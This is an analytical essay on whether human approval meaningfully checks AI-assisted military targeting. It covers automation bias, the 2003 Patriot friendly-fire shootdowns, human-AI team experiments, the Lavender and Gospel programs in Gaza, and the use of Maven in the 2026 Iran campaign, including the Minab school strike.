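The cases show that a person's approval isn't a sufficient check, even after eight hours of surveillance. They are a better argument for adding software than for removing the person. A program could have warned the crew of the Vincennes that the aircraft was climbing, or flagged the child in the courtyard.

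However, requiring the software and the operator to agree before a weapon fires will sometimes stop a correct attack. When the target is a fighter in a market, the usual result is that he escapes. On a ship, a crew member who mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner may get everyone on the ship killed, and as the software becomes more accurate, a larger share of his refusals will be mistakes. The argument from human error is therefore strongest for defence against incoming weapons, which also leaves the least time for human approval.

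### Machines without fear

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the most detailed case that machines could fight more humanely than soldiers, notably in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, even if that means the enemy destroys it. Fear and anger can't affect its judgement, and it won't discard evidence that contradicts what it expects, as he thinks the crew of the Vincennes did. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that compares each proposed attack with the rules of war and blocks any that break them. Such a robot could also report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

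Arkin had reason to worry about how soldiers treat civilians. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin claims only that robots might eventually do better than people, not that they would be perfect. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they could do better, but not a ban.

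Arkin's best point, that a machine can risk waiting before it fires, applies equally to a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot is in no danger and can lose the drone rather than fire too early. His argument is therefore a good reason to replace a frightened soldier at a checkpoint with a robot, but a weaker reason to let the robot fire without human approval. A commander who fears an ambush can also undo the robots' restraint by lowering the confidence the software requires before firing, which makes every robot under his command more likely to fire too early, as a frightened soldier might.

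The reply has limits. Remote crews still feel emotion, and the people who approved the Kabul strike feared for the troops at the airport although they were in no danger themselves. If jamming cuts the link, a pilot also can't exercise the patience that distance allows him. Arkin's governor might then be the only restraint left, and a drone with a good governor would be safer than a drone without one.

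### Faults that every copy shares

A software fault affects every drone that runs the software, while one pilot's bad habit affects only his own missions. Suppose an update causes a drone like the Hornet to mistake a common civilian van for a military one on one flight in 20. At 110 flights a day, roughly Ukraine's rate last summer, the fault would cause five or six wrong strikes a day, or about 77 in two weeks. A pilot with the same misconception who flew five missions a day would make one such mistake every four days. In both cases someone has to notice the mistakes, and a drone's owners have little chance of doing so if it transmits nothing.

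Software is also easier to correct, because one update can fix a whole fleet, while retraining thousands of pilots takes months. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers favour small models partly because they can retrain them quickly as conditions change. People also repeat each other's errors when they work from the same faulty intelligence or careless orders. The objection that errors spread is therefore weak where a force examines its strikes and updates its software within days, but strong in a mass attack on a single night, when every drone may make the same mistake before anyone has seen the first result.

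### The side that waits

Competition makes these drawbacks matter more to governments. Suppose two units, each with armed drones overhead, discover each other at the same moment. If one needs ten seconds to approve a strike and the other needs none, the slower unit may never get to fire. Commanders on both sides who expect this will want to drop the approval step, even if both sides would prefer a war in which everybody kept it.

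The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 followed this reasoning, citing adversaries' progress as a reason that completely autonomous systems might become necessary. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it working at an initial level by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Ukraine faces more direct pressure because its forces are outnumbered, and CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity for them.

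Schwarz and Dorsey reply in Asia Times that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its own duties under the law of war. They are right, but on most readings the law requires human approval only in some attacks, so a state could drop it in the others and still meet its duties. They also warn that a sensor error could cause fast autonomous systems to escalate a crisis into a war, and that leaders who misjudge what the systems can do might attack first. This is a serious danger between rivals at peace whose forces patrol close together, but it matters less to a country that is already fighting for its survival.

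A narrower reply is more convincing where civilians are present. Speed decides a duel between two armed units, but the drone over the market isn't in a duel. The number of strikes doesn't make confirmation impractical either. Checking each of the 10,000 Hornet strikes for a full minute would have taken one person less than two hours a day. The obstacle there was the lack of a communications link, not a shortage of people or time.

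An enemy can exploit a rule that drones may not attack in a town without human approval. Fighters who know the rule can set up jammers there and fire rockets from between the houses. A force that keeps to the rule gives them some shelter, and its own towns may be hit as a result. The law already imposes a similar disadvantage, since an attacker still has duties towards civilians when an enemy hides behind them, but a government that is losing a war may decide to accept no more restrictions than the law requires.

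A treaty could remove part of the pressure by binding both sides, but each would have trouble checking that the other complied, because whether a drone waits for approval can depend on a software setting that nobody can see from outside. Investigators can sometimes learn the setting from wreckage, as the Ukrainians say they did in Zaporizhzhia, but only if they can read the software. Ukraine encrypts the software on its drones to stop Russia from copying it, and Russia could start doing the same.

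## Why operators tend to approve what the machine proposes

An armed force that fears a faster enemy may drop human approval, or it may keep the rule and find that its operators almost never refuse. Much of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can lead operators to act on bad advice or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. Acting on bad advice is the main concern where a person must approve each engagement, since the rule exists to stop wrong target nominations.

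### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two allied aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes one of the shootdowns in detail.

Late on 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in line with their rules for self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

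The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the board thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could talk to headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

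On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which would make two of the 11 targets they shot down friendly aircraft. That fits the friendly fire rate of 18 per cent of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

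Later reviews differed on what was to blame. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor systems for telling friend from foe, a problem it called "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cited training. The officers who controlled Patriot fire had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years,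 and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that the Army had built automation bias into its organisation. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, its training relied on rote drills, and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a mode that required an operator's confirmation, and the operator confirmed the wrong track.

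The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fit the definition of automation bias only loosely, because almost nothing they could see contradicted the screen. A more sceptical crew with the same equipment could have done little except wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have got the Patriot crew killed if the missile had been real. Their approval would have been a better safeguard if they had had a working link to headquarters.

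Automating the air defences would have made more sense under heavy missile attack, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but the United States and its allies quickly won control of the air. After that, fewer of the objects on the radar were enemy missiles and more were friendly aircraft, so a larger share of the alarms was bound to be false. The soldiers at the screen had no way of noticing this change.

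### A good record and rare mistakes

The Patriot's record was worse than its reputation. In 1991, one battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, and Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses this case to show how software contributes to accidents. But a machine can also earn its operators' trust, and deferring to it can then seem sensible.

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 990 of them correctly. An operator studying the video judges nine in ten nominations rightly, whether the software was right or wrong. He will doubt 99 of the correct nominations and nine of the wrong ones, so only one doubt in 12 is justified. He decides rightly 900 times if he acts on every doubt, and 990 times if he approves everything. An operator who learns how his doubts turn out will be inclined to ignore them, and a commander who scores operators on accuracy will encourage him to do so.

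The figures are invented, but they show why a conscientious person might stop refusing. If the software were right only 700 times in 1,000, the same operator would doubt 70 correct nominations and 270 wrong ones, so about four in five doubts would be justified. Accuracy alone also doesn't reflect the difference for civilians, since an operator who acts on his doubts approves one wrong strike instead of the ten he would approve by accepting everything. Sparing those nine people means letting 99 real targets go, and whether that is worth it depends on what those targets were about to do and how many bystanders were near them.

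Operators also pay less attention when mistakes are rare, even if they know the machine can fail. At 20 nominations a day, ten errors in 1,000 come to about one every five days, and it is hard to keep looking for something that usually isn't there. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes, but its operator probably catches a smaller share of them.

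In 2016 Jon McNeill, then the president of the car maker Tesla, described the effect in himself after trying its Autopilot driving system. He wrote in an email that he had missed motorway exits "because I was immersed in emails or calls", and acknowledged that this was not a recommended use. As president, he was almost certainly well informed about the product. Weeks later, a driver who had been watching a film with Autopilot engaged died when the car hit a white trailer that the system had failed to distinguish from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

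Using AI for a long time may also weaken people's ability to notice when they are tired, biased or short of information. Holland Michel (2026) refers to a growing body of research on this in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece that gives no figures.

### Seconds to decide and a screen that looks certain

An operator in a hurry has more reason to accept a recommendation without checking it. In an early experiment on this, described in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper version of a decision aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that the US Navy was designing so that controllers could redirect it in flight. The participants were 64 engineering students, who had about 90 minutes of training and had to pass a quiz first. They were told that an urgent new target had appeared, and they chose which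 missile to send to it from a printed table. Each student did this once with marks ranking the computer's three preferred missiles and once without. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

The students chose significantly faster with the marks. The aid accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in decision times left after setting aside the other factors. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but students gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40). They decided just as quickly when the recommendation was wrong, so the conflicting intelligence does not seem to have made them pause. This is a clearer case of automation bias than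 the Tornado, because the students had the evidence against the machine in front of them. But each student made only one choice with the aid, so the result rests on few decisions. Cummings and Guerlain left the recommendation out of their next prototype, which showed only the missiles that could reach the target.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger test with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China and Japan. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

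People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. In the harder rounds, they changed them about 3.5 percentage points more often when the advice came from the algorithm. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the figure does not isolate the effect of time. Relying on advice is reasonable for someone who cannot see the aircraft's tail. A targeting officer with ten seconds of blurred video is in a similar position, and his lack of other information may be a bigger problem than bias.

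A display can also make a guess look like a fact. The Patriot's screen showed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon alone does not show the crew whether an object met the criteria easily or only just. Human Rights Watch warns that in current targeting software, the data behind a nomination may be incomplete or the inference faulty, and that neither the operator nor anyone who reads the report afterwards may be able to tell. The operator then applies the law using information he cannot check.

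Some of these displays come from the way armed forces buy software. Ding argues that if operators first try a system in final testing, they may find the interface confusing when it is too late to change the basic design. He presents this as an alternative to theories that trace accidents to the system's complexity or the unit's culture, but the Patriot case suggests that such causes can operate together.

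### What it costs to refuse

An operator who approves a nominated target can point to the software if asked why, while one who refuses has only his own judgement to offer. If the man he spared later fires a rocket, his decision will be scrutinised. A wrong approval may never come to light, because the people who count the dead may record the victim as a fighter. This suggests that operators have a personal reason to approve, but the evidence is indirect. None of the field's experiments on military tasks put a superior in the room or made refusing awkward.

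Operators also have a psychological reason to refuse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. On that basis, an officer reviewing drone strikes should find it easier to refuse, since killing a civilian is an act and letting a fighter go is an omission. Air defence crews are in a different position because inaction can kill them and the people they protect. An officer whose unit measures itself by the number of targets it strikes may also come to see refusal as a failure he has to explain.

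An institution can side with a machine against the people who dispute it. In Britain, a faulty accounting system at the Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as automation bias, because the organisation found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves than that the software was wrong. The system involved no AI and no weapons, but anyone who contests software that their superiors regard as infallible faces a similar problem. An officer may prefer not to challenge an expensive targeting system that the military has bought.

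### Distrusting a machine that is right

People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked it correctly. It is unclear whether distrust was the cause. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, but in 2026 they wrote that the crew rejected the system's output. The remedy depends on the cause, since a crew that disbelieves its display needs better reasons to trust it, while one too stressed to read it needs something else, perhaps a simpler display.

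Training can push operators towards one error or the other. Aegis and Patriot offer similar modes, from identification by hand to automatic firing with a human veto. Unlike the Army with its Patriots, the Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying each track. Its 1991 training material warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment could be faulty, but also told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, they must assume the contact was an enemy. A crew trained that way might well have fired on the Tornado too, because scepticism about the equipment protects a friendly aircraft only if the crew holds fire when in doubt.

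How much people rely on a machine's advice also varies with their knowledge of AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment, the predicted chance that people would change their answer after the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about a technology overrate it, while those who know more also know its limits. Confidence in one's own ability had a clearer effect. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time on an algorithm's advice, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, these figures measure how much people relied on it, not who relied on it wisely.

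In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Since the AI was wrong in only about half the rounds, the share of bad advice that people followed was roughly twice as high. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, the estimated share was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

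Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from the kind of person who goes to West Point. The civilians also answered in 2022, before three years of public experience with chatbots, which could account for some of the difference.

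The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that undue distrust is far more common than undue trust. These rates are probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the respondent already agreed with the AI. The researchers describe it as covering advice that contradicted a respondent's first answer. But 702 civilians with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 the paper counts. A respondent who was right from the start would then count as having rejected good advice.

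### People with AI against the better of the two

A confirmation rule assumes that a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in fields from medicine to image classification. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as under a confirmation rule. Measured in standard deviations so that different tasks could be combined, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23.

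The average combines two opposite patterns. When the AI was better than people at the task, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 81, and the two together 90. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

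Newer AI has not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an updated version of the analysis that covers only generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots, and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October it had drawn on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Where researchers had also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The human checks on the agents' work were small, and only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that second comparison, but it is persuasive that the two analyses agree when they share almost no papers.

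These findings weaken the idea that adding a person always helps. If software identifies fighters better than an operator from the same video, the operator's refusals may lower overall accuracy. But average accuracy counts letting a fighter go and killing a bystander as equal errors, which the law of war does not. In most of the experiments, the person could also replace the AI's answer with any other, whereas an operator under a confirmation rule can only stop a strike. The bird photographs are the better comparison when the operator knows something the software does not.

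The pooled results are also unclear about whether it would help to show the AI's confidence or the reasons for its answer. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that explained itself. An explanation can make users more accurate on average and still make a wrong answer more convincing, and neither analysis settles whether that happens.

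### From students to targeting staff

Most of this evidence comes from people who have never worked on a target list. Cummings and Guerlain tested students, and Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public. The West Point cadets will become officers, but they had little at stake, since taking part earned them bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. Published tests with serving targeting staff are scarce. In the 2026 analysis, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so professionals may differ from the online samples in ways that are hard to predict.

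The experiments were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, too little time to build trust through weeks of good results or to lose concentration on a night shift. The aircraft task had a definite answer, but an operator may see a man digging beside a road who doesn't fit neatly into any category. The researchers could not test whether people miss a threat that the machine fails to report. Training and the gravity of the decision might make officers more careful than the volunteers, while fatigue and pressure from superiors might make them less careful.

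In one respect, the aircraft experiments probably understate how far operators defer. Participants identified the aircraft before they saw any advice, so deferring to the AI meant changing an answer they had already given. An operator who receives a nomination sees the machine's answer first and may never form one of his own.

Even so, the results show that a person's approval can be meaningful. The cadets resisted more than nine in ten wrong recommendations when they could check the picture themselves. The Patriot crew was trained and had a full minute, but had no independent way to check what the symbol stood for. Access to information from outside the machine therefore seems to matter at least as much as the operator's attitude to the machine.

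The causes of deference also make approval rates hard to interpret. With the software that is right 990 times in 1,000, a superb operator who rejects all ten wrong nominations and mistakenly rejects 1 per cent of the correct ones approves 98 per cent, while an operator who has stopped looking approves 100 per cent. With the town software from the earlier example, which is right only 27 per cent of the time, a 98 per cent approval rate would mean that hundreds of wrong nominations in every 1,000 had passed. Reports from recent wars that operators approved nearly everything therefore need to be read alongside the share of nominations that were wrong.

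## Approval of machine-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, software nominated targets and people approved the strikes, so both campaigns formally had human confirmation. They show how that confirmation can weaken when software nominates thousands of targets. Most of the details come from unnamed officers and officials, and neither Israel nor the United States has published the records that could confirm or refute them.

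### Lavender and Gospel

The fullest account of the Israeli practice is *'Lavender'*, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials (+972 Magazine, 2024). They described Lavender as a program that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

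The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists clues that such a program might use, such as frequent changes of phone or address. These changes are much weaker evidence in a war that has driven most of the population from their homes than they may be in peacetime. One officer complained that the developers had trained Lavender on a loose definition of a Hamas operative, which included civil defence workers.

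A second program, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), nominates buildings. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report described it as generating targets "almost automatically". The Israeli military confirmed in November 2023 that Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas staff had previously found 50 a year. Only the unnamed officers have described a third program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when a man marked as a target came home, often to his family.

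Early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the program had chosen somebody or looking at the raw intelligence, according to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024). One officer said people often acted as a "rubber stamp", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. He used the time to check that the target was male, usually just by hearing a voice, because the armed groups have no women. This check would reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not to his brother, and it could not protect a civilian man whom the program had mistaken for a militant.

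The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, based on a check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war that found 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then approved the lists for wide use. But a link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because Hamas also ran government ministries. Nor can an officer use an error rate estimated from a sample to determine whether a particular person was listed wrongly.

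If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. If one in five of those mistaken entries led to a woman, listening for a male voice would remove 740 of them and leave 2,960.

The Israeli military rejected the account in a written reply to the Guardian, which had received the material from +972 (Fortune, 2024). The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

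The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described using machine learning to find militants who resembled known ones. He added that people still made the decisions, so the military may mean that software only suggests possible militants and an analyst identifies them. The second part concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Without logs of the approvals, nobody outside the army can tell how often officers followed the rules.

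Later evidence supports the general account more than its details. Human Rights Watch documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, including Lavender and Gospel, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces had followed the law. Neither investigation timed the reviewers, so the 20-second figure for reviews still rests mainly on one officer's description of his own work.

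### The cost of ten minutes

Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The table shows how long this would take 25 reviewers working eight hours a day.

| Time per name | Hours for 37,000 names | Working days for 25 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 1,233 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 31 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 185 |

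A month's work for 25 people is not much for an army that called up some 300,000 reservists that October. Far fewer people know Arabic and can read intelligence files, but 100 such analysts could have finished in eight days. The real workload was probably smaller, because the army did not bomb everyone Lavender marked. The workload alone therefore does not explain such short reviews. Commanders either thought longer reviews would not change enough decisions, or wanted the targets sooner.

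More time might have changed many of the decisions. The careful reviewer in the earlier market town example rejects 80 per cent of wrong nominations and 5 per cent of correct ones. Here he would remove 2,960 of the 3,700 mistakes, compared with 740 for the voice check, but would also reject 1,665 correct nominations. At ten minutes per name, he would spend about 6,000 hours more than the officer who takes 20 seconds, and would spare 2,220 more people, which is less than three hours of work for each. These figures are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the extra hours were a good reason not to check.

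An officer learns little more from ten minutes with a voice recording than from the first 20 seconds, so letting officers skip the raw intelligence probably did more damage than giving them so little time. Checking a target's name also does not protect his neighbours. The officers said that they sometimes bombed a house after the target had left, because hours had passed since the alert. Preventing this would have required checking again, just before the strike, who was inside.

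### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post story. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

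Officials have said that software helped set this pace. In March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how commanders use Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify a target, receive a suggested course of action and order the strike, all on one screen. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign, said that AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He did not name the tools.

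The role of Anthropic's model Claude in Maven is less certain. Reece (2026) quotes a Washington Post passage in which two people said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets before the war, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps Maven's other components work together but does not itself recommend targets. It adds that Maven could do most of its work before Claude was added.

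People who spoke to the BBC said that analysts gave Claude and other language models information from satellite images and drone footage, and that the models helped to identify potential targets and write one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, whose terms of use it had disputed. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to the BBC's sources, Claude had still been supporting operations against Iran the week before.

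For the person approving a strike, it matters less than it seems whether Claude proposed targets or only summarised documents. If a one-page report omits the only document identifying a building as a clinic, the superior who reads the report will not know to ask whether the building is one.

Cooper said in March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and in April that "humans are always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). He did not say in either statement how long anybody looked at a target or what they looked at. Defense One reports Joshi's outline of the process, which broadly matches the targeting steps in Air Force doctrine, including a no-strike list of places such as schools and a lawyer who advises the commander.

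Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers would also look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, they could request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. American doctrine also offers an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but it is unclear whether anybody asked for this vetting.

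The number of targets did not rule out careful review here either. If an analyst needed two hours to compare one building with recent satellite images, maps and public websites, checking 1,000 first-day targets would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. Analysts would have less time to check targets that appeared during the fighting, but planners had picked many of the first day's targets in advance.

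### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The provincial governor said this happened at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Other counts exceed 170.

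Public evidence shows that the building was visibly a school. It stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. According to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), online maps labelled the building as a school, and its website had information about pupils and teachers.

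The rest comes largely from anonymous officials. In March they told several news organisations that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. They said Centcom had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the main database of foreign military sites. Bloomberg's sources later said that one intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and had recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

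Officials involved in the Pentagon's full investigation told Bloomberg that staff loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. They said the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some at Centcom expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

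The investigators also pointed to cuts in the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site, partly because planners had decided not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

The school therefore passed through several stages of human review, but the extra stages gave little protection because the reviewers seem to have relied on the same record. Suppose five people check a target and each has an even chance of noticing a mistake. All five will miss it only about three times in 100 if they look at different evidence, but every time if they all read one database entry that wrongly calls the building a military facility and nobody looks further.

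Planners had years to check the building, unlike a moving vehicle. They were rushed because of the decision to strike so much at once, and Human Rights Watch's argument against excusing time pressure that an attacker creates for itself closely fits this case. United Nations investigators reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd the same day were war crimes. The alleged crime was launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The investigators' report is not binding on any court.

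The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon says its investigation is continuing, although the officials who spoke to Bloomberg called the report all but complete. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* quoted unnamed sources who said officials meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would press for its release. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, according to a RegioNews summary of a story in The Atlantic.

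### Whether AI played a part at Minab

No published evidence shows that AI misidentified the school or caused the strike. The mistake was in a database maintained by people, and it predated the campaign by years. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list over decades. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

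Officials with direct knowledge of the investigation make a narrower claim, that staff relied too much on Maven and so failed to catch a mistake that people had made. Their direct knowledge makes the claim credible, but they spoke anonymously and the report that might support them is unpublished. Palantir denies the claim. It told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

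These accounts are compatible. Analysts may have left a wrong entry in the database while other staff assumed the software would catch it, and the software may never have had that function. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was responsible for data quality, but that users often misunderstand what such tools do. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike Palantir added a feature that rechecks intelligence for signs that would disqualify a target, and that it has already found some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's point that software could have helped, but it also suggests that in February nobody had set up Maven to do this check.

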